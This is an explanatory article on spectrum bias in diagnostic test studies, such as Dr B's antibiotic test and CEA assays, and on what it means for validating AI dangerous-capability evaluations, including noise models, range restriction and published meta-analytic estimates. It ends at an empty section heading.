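# Spectrum Bias: Validating AI Evaluations on Clear-Cut and Borderline Cases

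## What spectrum bias is and why it matters for AI evaluations

Spectrum bias arises in diagnostic testing because a test's measured accuracy depends on which people researchers try it on, so a figure from one group can mislead doctors who use the test on another. The risk is greatest when researchers check a test only on very ill and plainly healthy people, because doctors mostly want a test for the doubtful cases in between. Medical researchers have written about the problem since the 1970s. It also matters for the evaluations AI developers use to judge whether a model has a dangerous capability, since an evaluation may have been validated only on models that clearly had the capability or clearly lacked it.

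Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, illustrate the problem with a hypothetical family doctor, Dr B. He is considering a new test for bacterial infection to help him decide which patients with upper respiratory symptoms might benefit from antibiotics, and he finds two reports on it. In the first, researchers compared 40 patients with bacterial infections from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 controls from the same hospital's orthopaedic clinic, and reported a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 97%. In the second, researchers tested a cross-section of the general population, 10% of whom had a bacterial infection, and found a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%.

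Sensitivity is the share of infected people who test positive, and specificity is the share of uninfected people who test negative. To compute either, researchers need another way to determine who is infected, called the reference standard. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) defines it as the best available method for establishing whether someone has the condition, though that method can still make errors.

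What Dr B wants to know is how likely infection is in a patient who tests positive, and that depends also on how common infection is among his patients. The example puts it at about 10%. Worked out for 1,000 patients, 100 of them infected, the two reports lead to different medicine:

| | With the hospital figures | With the general-population figures |
|---|---|---|
| Infected patients who test positive | 97 of 100 | 72 of 100 |
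| Uninfected patients who test positive | 27 of 900 | 72 of 900 |
| Chance that a positive result means infection | 78% | 50% |

In the hospital study, 40 of every 100 people had an infection, and a positive result meant infection about 96% of the time. Dr B knows that infection is rarer in his own practice, and he correctly adjusts for this to get 78%. But he also assumes that the study's 97% sensitivity and 97% specificity apply in his practice, which they do not.

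The two studies differ in case mix: the make-up of the group tested, above all how many people in it lie close to the line between having the condition and not having it. A hospital clinic's patients have presumably been ill enough to need a specialist, and its orthopaedic patients came about their bones and joints. A general population includes people with slight infections and people with ailments that resemble one. These are borderline cases, on either side of the line, and a test misjudges them more often because a small error is enough to tip them over. Usher-Smith and colleagues give a homelier example. A pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic, where nearly every woman is either definitely pregnant or keeping a pregnant friend company, than in the wider community, where some women are in the first weeks. (Strictly, neither of Dr B's reports covers his own patients,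 who are people who feel ill enough to see a doctor. The second is merely much nearer.)

Case mix usually depends on how a study recruits people. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, described sampling diseased and healthy people separately as using separate "gates". In a single-gate design, researchers recruit one group by one rule, before anyone knows who has the disease. Cohen and colleagues cite a study that admitted consecutive adults with suspected pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, because they had symptoms such as sudden breathlessness. In a two-gate design, researchers recruit known positives by one rule and known negatives by another. Dr B's first report uses a two-gate design, and his second uses a single-gate design.

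Usage varies. In *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE’s diagnostic guidance*, Olsen, Zhelev and colleagues (2019) reviewed 17 pieces of guidance from Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence and the evidence reports behind them, and counted 53 different labels for study designs. One evidence report used "single-gate" for a study that recruited only patients who had the condition, which is close to the opposite of what Rutjes and colleagues meant.

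Whether a two-gate study is misleading depends on whom it recruits. Researchers could recruit mild cases through one gate and people with the same complaints from a different cause through the other, but they tend not to. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that this kind of sampling often picks people whose disease status is more clear-cut than in clinical practice. A study in which all the positives and negatives are clear-cut is an extreme-group validation. Rutjes and colleagues consider such contrasts useful early in a test's development, when the question is whether it detects anything at all. For measuring overall performance, they want a two-gate study to closely mimic one that recruits patients as they come.

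### Where the idea came from

Ledley and Lusted, early writers on probability in diagnosis, held that sensitivity and specificity depend on the physiology of the disease and not on the population tested, according to *An ontological analysis of medical Bayesian indicators of performance*. On this older view, Dr B should expect his two reports to agree, and any gap between two large studies would come from chance or bad technique.

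In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) reviewed a series of investigations to find out why so many diagnostic tests had proved valueless after an optimistic introduction into medicine. They identified two problems. First, if researchers do not choose a broad enough range of diseased and non-diseased patients, the test may seem better than it is at both confirming and excluding disease. Second, if the people who interpret the test and the people who establish the true diagnosis do not work independently, each can influence the other's judgement, which also makes the test look better than it is. Their two examples of tests that disappointed after early enthusiasm were the carcinoembryonic antigen test and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test.

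Carcinoembryonic antigen is a substance found in tumours of the gut and in the fetal gut. Phil Gold's group in Montreal detected it in the blood of 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum, and in no healthy people. LeBel, Deodhar and Brown (1972) describe this result and their own tests at the Cleveland Clinic in *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system*. When they first tried the assay, it detected only 65% of these cancers. An improved version detected 46 of 56, or 82%.

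Their results on people without cancer bear more directly on case mix. Across both rounds, 3 of 57 healthy people tested positive. In the second round, so did 28 of 38 patients with colitis, ileitis or diverticulitis, which are inflammatory bowel conditions, though none of these patients showed signs of cancer under the microscope. Specificity works out to about 95% among the healthy people and about 26% among those with inflamed bowels. A doctor who suspects bowel cancer is far more likely to be seeing a patient like those in the second group.

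Case mix does not fully explain the disappointing results, though. LeBel and colleagues had technical trouble in their first round, when only 60% of samples were usable, and they suspected that the assay was detecting related substances along with the antigen. They also found no link between antigen level and tumour size or stage, so their data do not support the idea that the Montreal patients simply had more advanced cancers, although Moore and colleagues did report such a link. Moore and colleagues had also tested 41 patients with colitis and found only one positive, who turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues thought the results might differ because most of Moore's patients came from an outpatient group, while their own were extremely ill and needed surgery. A borderline case is one that resembles cases on the other side, whether or not it is mild, so if they were right, the hard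 negatives for this test were the sickest people without cancer.

The nitro-blue tetrazolium test went into use in 1968. According to *The Use of the Nitroblue Tetrazolium Test in Blood Granulocytes*, it relies on a colourless dye that active white blood cells turn greyish-blue, and doctors have used the test both as a general indicator of infection and for a rare immune disorder of infants.

### Bias or effect

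Ransohoff and Feinstein list "spectrum" and "bias" separately in the title of their 1978 paper, and their abstract uses "bias" only for the second problem, the lack of independence. Later writers combined the two words. Usher-Smith and colleagues point out that the 1978 paper never used the phrase "spectrum bias", and they avoid it themselves, preferring "effect". Mulherin and Miller had also preferred "effect" in their 2002 paper, "Spectrum bias or spectrum effect?"

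The argument for the word "effect" is that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group, as *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* puts it. If Dr B's first report is sound, the test does tell throat-clinic patients with bacterial infections from orthopaedic patients 97% of the time. The error arises only if Dr B, or whoever wrote the report, claims the same figure for people with sore throats in a family practice.

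Testing on a wide range of cases does not guarantee a useful number either. Writing for family doctors, Willis (2008) notes in *Spectrum bias* that studies tend to report average performance across broad populations, while a doctor needs to know the performance in a particular patient's subgroup.

Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, take a third position, which they credit to Goehring and colleagues. They call any variation in sensitivity or specificity between groups an effect, and call it a bias only when it also changes the likelihood ratio. For a positive result, this ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate (1 minus specificity). Multiplying the odds of disease before the test by the ratio gives the odds after it. Sensitivity and specificity can both shift while the ratio barely changes, in which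 case a doctor should draw nearly the same conclusion from a positive result.

Elie and Coste applied this to 1,781 women who had a cervical smear test. Among women at routine screening, sensitivity was 70% and specificity 94%, for a likelihood ratio of about 12. Among women whom doctors had referred after an abnormal smear, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 60%, for a ratio of about 2.3. This is a bias in their sense, because a positive smear is much stronger evidence at routine screening. Age also altered sensitivity and specificity, but it had no independent influence on the likelihood ratios in routine readings of the smears, so for those readings they counted it only as an effect. Dr B's test clearly has a bias by their criterion, because its ratio is 32 in the hospital study and 9 in the general population.

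Elie and Coste grant that "bias" may mislead, since it usually refers to a badly designed study. Much of the disagreement goes away if we use "spectrum effect" for the change in a test's measured accuracy when the range of cases changes, and "spectrum bias" for the avoidable mistake of claiming that accuracy measured on one range holds for another.

### Capability evaluations, thresholds and cutoffs

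A capability evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, such as answer questions about virology or find flaws in software. Developers of the most advanced models use these tests to judge how dangerous a model might be. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its members' practices as of April 2025. Developers state in advance which capabilities would pose an intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, such as the ability to help people with basic technical training create and deploy biological or chemical weapons. They then assess whether a model has those capabilities, and use the results to help decide which safeguards to put in place and whether to continue development.

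The stated level of real ability is the capability threshold. Evaluations return a score, so developers also need a cutoff, the score above which they will treat a model as past the threshold. (The Forum calls cutoffs "evaluation thresholds", so the two are easy to confuse.) For example, a developer might set the cutoff on a virology test at the average score of specialists with doctorates, reasoning that a model scoring well below them cannot replace their help.

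The threshold describes what the model could bring about in the world, and the cutoff is a number that somebody picked. A developer can define the threshold carefully and still put the cutoff in the wrong place. Medicine has a milder form of the same distinction. Usher-Smith and colleagues treat diabetes as a true fasting glucose of 7.0 mmol/L or more, while a clinic has only a measured value, which may be slightly off. Those two values are at least in the same units, unlike the share of exam questions a model answers correctly and the help a novice would get from it in a laboratory. The Forum says that one of the hardest parts of such an assessment is deciding what test performance amounts to a meaningful lowering of the barriers to harm.

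A reference standard is also hard to obtain, since nobody can let people attempt a real attack to see whether the model helps. The closest substitute is what the Forum calls a threat simulation, in which novices carry out a harmless stand-in for the core steps, some with the model and some without, and researchers compare their success rates. The Forum suggests that such data, where they exist, can show what score on a cheaper test corresponds to real assistance.

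Now suppose a developer wants to show that its cheaper test works. It runs the test on a small model from some years ago and on its newest model, and the newest scores far higher. This is an extreme-group validation with models in place of patients. A common measure of accuracy is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen positive above a randomly chosen negative. An evaluation that ranked every large new model above every small old one would get a perfect 1.0, though nobody needed a test to tell those models apart. The decisions that matter are about models whose makers don't know which side of the threshold they are on. As with Dr B's hospital report, the question is whether we can infer anything about the hard comparison from good results on the easy one.

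The Forum recognises part of this in its own advice. It says that when a new model appears far from any threshold, even a significant measurement error would not suggest that the model is near one, and a modest gain on benchmarks need not trigger deeper testing. As models approach a threshold, extrapolating from benchmarks to real ability becomes less reliable, and a small gain in score could reflect meaningful progress towards danger. This is a judgement by practitioners, and measuring how much less reliable extrapolation becomes would require models near the threshold whose ability is already known.

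In AI evaluations, a "case" can be a whole model, as in the example above, where the question is whether the model is past the threshold. It can also be a single output, where the question might be whether an answer contains dangerous instructions or whether an attempt at a task succeeded. The test for single outputs is a classifier or another AI model acting as judge, and its developers may have checked it only on blatant violations and harmless small talk. One evaluation often involves both kinds of case, because the judge's marks on the outputs add up to the model's score. A very weak model mostly produces clear failures, and a very strong one mostly produces clear successes. A model near the threshold probably produces more half-right answers than either. If so, a judge that is weak on borderline outputs will make most of its mistakes on the models whose scores matter most.

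## Why accuracy falls near the dividing line

A test can go wrong on borderline cases for two reasons, which need different remedies. First, the score carries some random error, so a case just over the line sometimes lands on the wrong side by chance. Second, the score may track the wrong quantity, one that correlates with the trait across very different cases but not across similar ones. An extreme-group validation can miss either fault, because a test with either can separate clear-cut cases almost perfectly.

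### Noise

Suppose every model has a true ability X on some scale, and a model is truly positive if its X is above a capability threshold of 0. Nobody can observe X directly, but the evaluation gives a score equal to X plus a random error. The error follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The developer sets the cutoff for the score at 0 as well.

A model with X = 2 is missed only if the error comes out below −2, which happens 2.3% of the time. The test therefore catches such a model 97.7% of the time. Models closer to the line need less bad luck to slip under it:

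| True ability X | Chance that the score lands above the cutoff |
|---|---|
| 3 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 97.7% |
| 1 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% |
| 0.1 | 54.0% |

The negatives mirror this, so a model at −0.5 gets a false alarm 30.9% of the time. The test is the same in every row, but its measured sensitivity is an average over whichever positives the researchers chose. They will measure about 99% if half their positives sit at 2 and half at 3, but about 77% if half sit at 0.5 and half at 1.

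In symbols, let Φ(x) be the chance that a model with true ability x scores above the cutoff, which is what the table lists, and let g(x) describe how the chosen positives are spread over the abilities above the line. Then:

sensitivity = ∫ Φ(x) g(x) dx, over all x above 0

Sensitivity is the chance that the test catches a model at each level of ability above the line, multiplied by the share of the positives at that level and summed over all the levels. Specificity is the same kind of sum over the negatives, with Φ(−x), the chance of a correct negative, in place of Φ(x). A published sensitivity combines Φ, which is a property of the test, with g, which depends on who chose the cases, and a reader can't separate them without knowing how far from the line the cases were.

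Most medical comparisons can't isolate this mechanism, because mild and severe patients differ in many other ways. A laboratory study of police drug checks comes closer, because the experimenter controlled severity through the dose. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* describes how Bigelow gave volunteers the same drugs at different doses and had trained officers judge who was under the influence. For every drug tested this way, the officers were less accurate at spotting people on the lower dose. The accuracy figures that Bigelow highlighted came from doses three and six times the usual prescription level.

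Usher-Smith and colleagues ran simulations with essentially the same noise model, in which a person has the disease if their true value X is 7 or more. In their first simulation the whole population forms one bell-shaped curve, so many people have values near 7. In the second there are two separate humps, one mostly healthy and one mostly diseased, with few people between them. They compare the two at the same prevalence, with 20% of people diseased:

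| | One bell-shaped population | Two separated groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 98% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Chance that a positive result means disease | 81% | 96% |

(The last row follows from the other two and the 20% prevalence.) Prevalence can't explain the gap, since it is the same in both columns. Usher-Smith and colleagues say the two-humped situation could arise in a two-gate study. They link Dr B's hospital report to the two-humped simulation and his general-population report to the bell-shaped one. The second pair doesn't match closely, because the general-population report had a specificity of 92% at 10% prevalence, while specificity in the simulation is already 95% at 20% prevalence and rises as prevalence falls.

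A change in case mix can move sensitivity and specificity in opposite directions. Suppose, as before, that the error has a standard deviation of 1, and that the models' abilities form a bell curve with the same standard deviation. If the curve is centred on the line, half the models are positive, and sensitivity and specificity are both 75%. If the centre moves one unit below the line, only 16% of the models are positive, and most of those are barely above it, so sensitivity falls to 68%. Specificity rises to 84% because many negatives are now far below the line. Usher-Smith and colleagues found the same pattern when they moved their bell curve past the line, with sensitivity and specificity varying by 30% and likelihood ratios changing tenfold. They warn that a test developed on hospital patients will typically show lower sensitivity and higher specificity when doctors use it for screening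 in primary care. A developer who validates an evaluation on its latest large models and then screens a batch of smaller ones should expect a shift in the same direction.

A developer can reduce noise by using more questions. If the errors on different questions are independent, four times as many questions halve the standard deviation of the error. A model at 0.5 is then as easy to classify as a model at 1 was before, so the test classifies it correctly 84.1% of the time. With sixteen times as many questions, the figure is 97.7%. Whether a case is borderline therefore depends on how many standard deviations of the test's error separate it from the line. A model exactly on the line still has a 50% chance of falling on either side, however long the test is.

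### When the score follows the wrong quantity

Very sick people differ from healthy people in many ways besides the disease. They are often older, take more medicines and have spent more time in bed. Strong AI models also differ from weak ones in many ways. They write more fluently, follow instructions more reliably and know more about nearly everything. A test that responded only to one of these differences, and not to the disease or ability it was meant to measure, would still separate the extremes.

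Suppose that a developer wants to know whether models can help a novice fix a failing laboratory procedure, and sets the threshold at 60 on some true scale of that skill. It has a long multiple-choice test on virology. Unknown to the developer, the score depends entirely on general skill, because a careful reader can rule out the wrong options without knowing how to do the procedure. Four invented models take the test:

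| Model | General skill | Laboratory skill | Test score | Truly past the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small old model | 10 | 10 | 10 | No |
| Model A | 70 | 40 | 70 | No |
| Model B | 70 | 85 | 70 | Yes |
| Large new model | 95 | 95 | 95 | Yes |

If the developer validates the test on the small old model and the large new one, the test separates them perfectly. But models A and B have the same score, even though one is well past the threshold and the other well short of it. The difference might arise because the developer of model A removed laboratory protocols from the training data.

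More questions don't help here. A score of 70% on 100 independent questions has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points, so models A and B might score 67% and 74% by chance, and the test might seem to tell them apart. On 10,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.5 points, and the developer will clearly see that the two are tied. If model A had slightly more general skill than model B, a longer test would make the developer more confident in the wrong ranking.

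Usher-Smith and colleagues include a medical example among their sources of test error. Doctors use the level of B type natriuretic peptide, a substance in the blood, to help diagnose heart failure, but kidney failure and high blood pressure in the lungs can also raise it. Measuring the level more precisely would not show which of these conditions a patient has.

For AI models, there is good evidence that one general quantity lies behind many scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed results from July 2026 for 96 model configurations (a model run at a particular reasoning setting) on 12 benchmarks covering academic knowledge, scientific coding, long documents and simulated professional work. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, and a single factor accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in that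 factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a similar result for 156 models and 10 benchmarks, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variance. The two analyses aren't independent, since both use data published by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models.

On a different public leaderboard, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) found a dominant factor that appeared to be a proxy for model size. Kearns calls this factor problematic because researchers may mistake it for an ability when it mostly reflects the number of parameters.

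An old small model and a new large one differ so much in general capability that almost any benchmark would separate them, even one about poetry. An easy control is to give the same models a test of an unrelated skill. If that test separates them equally well, the validation provides little evidence that the virology test measures virology.

Even with one general axis, scores may not all measure the same thing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes model capability with a single number and finds that it predicts benchmark scores well, but notes that one model may beat another at coding and lose to it at understanding images. It cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second pattern in nearly the same data, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, which is common among Anthropic's Claude models. Models A and B are an exaggerated example of this. In Zhu's data, a simple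 average of the other benchmarks predicted 77% of the variance in the professional-work scores, and a three-factor model predicted 81%. This small improvement reversed when Zhu used decision trees instead, though those fitted the data worse. The remaining variance includes random error as well as specialised skill, so it gives only a loose upper limit on how much similar models differ.

None of those benchmarks was built to measure a dangerous capability. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of the AI safety benchmarks it examined correlated closely with general capability and the computing power used in training. Measures of weaponization risk had a significant negative correlation with general capability, so general capability helps predict those scores too.

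Dangerous capabilities probably do rise with general skill across large differences between models, so a test of general skill is a reasonable stand-in for a test of those capabilities. Zhu similarly notes that later models are better partly because of real progress, so adjusting for release date removes some real ability along with the trend. But the stand-in fails when the models being compared have the same general skill, as they nearly do when a developer compares this year's model with a rival's, or with a version of the same model trained on filtered data.

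### How much a correlation shrinks in a narrow group

Psychologists who study hiring and admissions have a formula for what happens to a correlation when the cases become more alike. Their standard example is the Graduate Record Examination, a test that applicants to American graduate schools take. Universities want to know how well it predicts performance among all applicants, but they see the performance only of the students they admit, whose scores are bunched towards the top. The correlation is usually lower in this narrower group, an effect they call range restriction. Hunter, Schmidt and Le (2006), in *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, give the formula:

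r = uρ / √(1 + (u² − 1)ρ²)

Here ρ is the correlation in the full group, r is the correlation in the narrow group, and u is the narrow group's standard deviation divided by the full group's.

Suppose an evaluation's score has a correlation of 0.9 with true ability across all models, from the oldest to the newest. Suppose also that the abilities of models near the threshold are a quarter as spread out, so u = 0.25. The numerator is then 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225, and the denominator is √(1 + (0.0625 − 1) × 0.81) ≈ √0.241 ≈ 0.49. The correlation among models near the threshold is therefore about 0.46.

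In the noise model, the correlation between scores and true ability falls when abilities are closer together, because the error stays the same size. If the error has a standard deviation of 1, a correlation of 0.9 means that true abilities have a standard deviation of about 2.06. Ability then accounts for 81% of the variance in scores and error for 19%. If the standard deviation of ability shrinks to a quarter of that, about 0.52, ability accounts for only 21% of the variance, and the correlation falls to 0.46, the square root of 0.21.

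| Spread of ability compared with all models | Correlation of score with ability | Pairs of models that the score ranks correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 0.90 | 86% |
| Half | 0.72 | 76% |
| A quarter | 0.46 | 65% |
| A tenth | 0.20 | 56% |

(The last column assumes that ability and error both follow normal distributions. Guessing would get 50%.)

How much a reported correlation falls among similar models depends on how strong it was to begin with, so readers can't apply a fixed correction. When the spread among models shrinks to a quarter of its original size, a correlation of 0.9 falls by about half, while one of 0.7 falls by about two-thirds, to 0.24. A small weakness in the correlation across the full range of models therefore becomes a larger one among similar models.

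Personnel researchers mostly run the calculation the other way, from the narrow group to the wide one, because they worry that a useful hiring test will look useless among people who have already been selected. *Correct correlations for restriction of range*, a manual page in R Documentation for the statistics program R, gives the reversed formula. In AI evaluation, the danger is usually instead that a developer sees a strong correlation over a wide range of models and expects it to hold near the threshold.

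The formula assumes, first, that the average score rises in a straight line with ability, with the same scatter at every level, and second, that the narrow group is chosen on ability alone. Gross and Fleischman (1983), in *Restriction of Range Corrections When Both Distribution and Selection Assumptions Are Violated*, tested what happens when both assumptions fail. They took real test scores from 913 schoolchildren, built six data sets that broke the first assumption, and picked subgroups by five different rules. When they used the formula to estimate the full-group result from each subgroup, the errors were fairly small only if the subgroup included most of the children. With 90% of them selected and the second assumption broken too, the estimates were off by up to 14%, and with 70% selected some were off by as much as 37%. The formula still did better than no correction in five of the six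 data sets. In the other it generally did worse, because the curve grew steeper and the scatter smaller at the top.

AI scores probably break the first assumption. A percentage score is noisiest in the middle of its range. On 100 independent questions, the standard error is 5 points for a model that gets half of them right and about 2 points for one that gets 95% right. If the threshold falls in the middle, the true correlation could therefore be lower than 0.46. But scores often rise fastest in the middle too, which would raise the correlation, so the net effect is hard to know without data.

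The second assumption matters more. Nobody can choose models by their true ability, so developers choose them by something else, such as release date, size or benchmark scores. When that other variable is only correlated with the variable of interest, Hunter and colleagues call this indirect range restriction and show that the ordinary formula corrects by too little. If a developer picks models of equal general skill and the evaluation measures only general skill, as with models A and B, the correlation among them is zero, whatever the formula predicts.

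Models picked because they scored near the cutoff all have nearly the same score, so the less able ones must have had better luck than the more able ones. Hunter and colleagues show that choosing people directly on a test score makes their true scores and errors negatively correlated, at −0.47 in their worked example. They conclude that researchers can't properly estimate the test's reliability within such a group.

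### When accuracy stays the same

Accuracy doesn't always depend on case mix. Usher-Smith and colleagues say that sensitivity and specificity are independent of case mix only if the condition is truly two-state or the test is perfect, and if the chance of a wrong result is the same for people with and without the condition. Carrying a particular genetic mutation is a two-state condition, because a person either has the mutation or doesn't. If the only errors come from a laboratory swapping 1 sample in 100, a carrier in a hospital is as likely to get a wrong result as a carrier outside one. For AI, whether a developer trained a model on a certain file is closer to a two-state condition than whether the model is dangerous.

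Errors can also be unrelated to severity when the condition is a matter of degree. If a clerk miscopies 5% of results regardless of how ill the patient is, and the test makes no other mistakes, sensitivity is 95% for mild and severe patients alike. In terms of the integral, Φ(x) is flat, so the choice of cases makes no difference to the average. (Usher-Smith and colleagues' requirement that errors be equally common on both sides is stricter than it needs to be. Sensitivity stays fixed if every positive has the same chance of a wrong result, even if that chance is different for the negatives.)

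*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (Van Amsterdam, 2024) gives a more general answer based on what causes what. It distinguishes two aspects of performance, discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a test separates positives from negatives, as measured by sensitivity, specificity and the area under the curve. Calibration is whether predicted probabilities are right, so that among patients given a 30% chance of disease, 30% have it. The paper defines a change in case mix as a change in how common the causes are, with no change in how they produce their effects.

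In diagnosis, the disease usually causes what the doctor observes, as pneumonia causes fever. A new setting changes how common pneumonia is, but by assumption people with pneumonia look the same everywhere. Sensitivity uses only the people with the disease and specificity only the people without it, so neither changes. Calibration does change, because a fever is weaker evidence of pneumonia where pneumonia is rare. In prognosis, the observed factors help to cause the outcome, as age and diabetes help to cause a heart attack years later. A new setting has a different mix of ages, but people with the same risk factors have the same risk in either place. Calibration therefore stays the same, but discrimination changes, because people with very different risks are easier to separate than people who are all near 50%.

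The result that the accuracy of diagnostic tests should hold steady depends on the assumption that people with the disease look the same everywhere, but the hospital's pneumonia patients are presumably sicker than the family doctor's. The result therefore doesn't contradict the spectrum effect, though it seems to at first. Ledley and Lusted's old view that sensitivity is a property of the disease would be right only under this assumption. Van Amsterdam accepts that a disease may be an abstraction and that reviews of diagnostic tests find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence.

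Van Amsterdam also covers a third arrangement, in which a common cause produces both the outcome and what the test observes. For example, smoking causes both lung cancer and the yellow fingers used to predict it. If the amount of smoking changes between settings, neither discrimination nor calibration is stable. Yellow fingers would separate lifelong heavy smokers with cancer from non-smokers without it, but would do little to identify the one patient with cancer in a ward of heavy smokers.

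Capability evaluations appear to belong here because general skill can drive both the test score and the dangerous capability, much as smoking does in the example. Even if the score measures exactly the right ability, that ability determines both the score and whether the model counts as past the threshold. In the noise model, suppose an AI model scores 0.5, slightly above the cutoff. If it comes from a group whose abilities are centred on the threshold with a standard deviation of 1, the chance that it is truly past the threshold is 64%. If the group is centred one unit below the threshold, the chance is 36%. A probability estimated in one group will therefore be wrong for the other, even though the score is the same.

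Van Amsterdam tested the theory on 1,170 later validations of 342 models for predicting heart disease, taken from a published review. Under the theory, the area under the curve should vary more between studies for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones. The variance of its relative change was about 8.2 times as large for prognostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This supports the theory only modestly, because just 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models and the review had no data to test the prediction about calibration.

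Van Amsterdam argues that if a test's discrimination and calibration both hold steady across two settings, the settings probably weren't meaningfully different, so the agreement is weak evidence that the test will work elsewhere. Stable discrimination with shifting calibration is stronger evidence for a diagnostic test, because it means the case mix changed and the test still separated positive from negative cases equally well. A developer who gets identical results on two sets of models should therefore first check whether the second set differed meaningfully from the first.

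## How much clear-cut groups have inflated accuracy in medicine

In a simulation, we can make the accuracy gap between clear-cut and borderline cases any size by choosing the numbers. Medical researchers have tried to measure the gap in real patients, mostly by comparing studies of the same test that recruited patients in different ways.

### The relative diagnostic odds ratio

Most of these researchers summarize a test's accuracy with a single number, the diagnostic odds ratio, which makes comparison easier. It is the odds of a positive result among people with the disease, divided by the odds of a positive result among people without it. A test no better than chance has an odds ratio of 1. In Dr B's hospital report, the odds are 97 to 3 among the infected and 3 to 97 among the uninfected, so the odds ratio is about 1,045. In his general-population report, the odds are 72 to 28 and 8 to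 92, so the ratio is about 30.

The relative diagnostic odds ratio is the odds ratio in studies with some design feature, divided by the odds ratio in studies of the same test without it. A value above 1 means the test looks better in studies with the feature. For Dr B's two reports it is about 35, far above the averages researchers have found in real studies.

A relative odds ratio of 3 corresponds to a smaller proportional rise in sensitivity and specificity. A test with a sensitivity and specificity of 80% has an odds ratio of 16. If a study's design triples that to 48, and the gain is split evenly, sensitivity and specificity both appear to be 87%. At a prevalence of 10%, a doctor relying on the study would believe that 43% of patients with a positive result have the disease, when the true figure is 31%.

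The odds ratio can also hide a spectrum effect, because a rise in sensitivity and a fall in specificity partly cancel out. In Elie and Coste's smear data, the odds ratio was about 37 at routine screening and 20 among referred women, less than a twofold difference, although a positive smear was five times stronger evidence at routine screening.

### Severe cases and healthy controls

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, examined 184 studies to see which design features were associated with higher accuracy. Studies that recruited diseased people and a separate control group had odds ratios 3.0 times as high as studies of ordinary clinical populations, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.0 to 4.5. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes this as a threefold overestimate of diagnostic performance, but the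 threefold difference was in the odds ratio. The category included any study with a separate control group, so the result doesn't show how much of the inflation came from extreme cases.

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) looked at this more closely in *Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies*. They recorded the design of all 487 studies in 31 meta-analyses, each of which pooled studies of one test. They left out every meta-analysis that Lijmer's group had used, so the two results are independent. They estimated the effect of each design feature with a statistical model that adjusted for the others and let the effect vary between tests. They also separated the two-gate studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls from those that avoided the extremes.

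The table gives their results for the features most relevant to case mix. The last column, calculated from their ratios, shows the apparent sensitivity and specificity of a test whose true values are both 80%, assuming the distortion affects both equally.

| Design feature | Studies | Relative odds ratio (95% interval) | An 80% test would appear to be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe cases and healthy controls | 5 | 4.9 (0.6 to 37.3) | 90% |
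| Other two-gate designs | 37 | 1.1 (0.4 to 3.4) | 81% |
| Some eligible patients skipped (non-consecutive recruitment) | 173 | 1.5 (1.0 to 2.1) | 83% |
| Patients chosen because a doctor had referred them for the test | 36 | 0.5 (0.3 to 0.9) | 74% |
| Patients likely to mislead the test left out | 85 | 0.9 (0.6 to 1.3) | 79% |
| Extra patients likely to mislead the test | 43 | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.7) | 80% |

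The 4.9 is the study's largest and least certain figure. Only 5 studies, in 2 of the 31 meta-analyses, compared severe cases with healthy controls. The interval runs from 0.6, which would mean the design makes tests look worse, to 37.3, which is more extreme than Dr B's invented example. Across that interval, the 80% test would score anywhere from 76% to 96%.

The inflation also differed between the two meta-analyses, although their studies nominally had the same design. It was severe for the Limulus assay, which uses an extract of horseshoe crab blood cells to detect infection with gram-negative bacteria, and much smaller for the CAGE questionnaire, a few questions about drinking that doctors use to detect alcohol abuse or dependence. Rutjes and colleagues estimated the variance of the design effect between tests at 0.7, which is a standard deviation of about 0.84 on the logarithmic scale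 of their model. A test one standard deviation from the average would therefore have an inflation 2.3 times larger or smaller. With an average of 4.9, the range is from about 2 to about 11, before counting the uncertainty in the average itself.

The figure of 1.1 for other two-gate designs suggests that separate recruitment does little harm if researchers avoid extreme groups, as the earlier paper on gates by some of the same researchers had argued. But its interval reaches 3.4, so a threefold inflation is also compatible with the data. The studies support the distinction between extreme and milder two-gate designs but don't establish it conclusively.

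The last two rows are harder to reconcile with the theory. Excluding patients whom a test is likely to misclassify should make it look better, and adding more of them should make it look worse, yet neither changed the odds ratio noticeably. Rutjes and colleagues caution against ignoring a feature just because they found no association, since its effect may vary between tests. They also had to rely on the original papers, whose reporting was often poor, and they couldn't examine the patients' clinical spectrum at all because too few papers described it. A rule that excludes a few hard-to-diagnose patients may also change the case mix very little, and the model could not account for this.

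### How borderline cases drop out of ordinary studies

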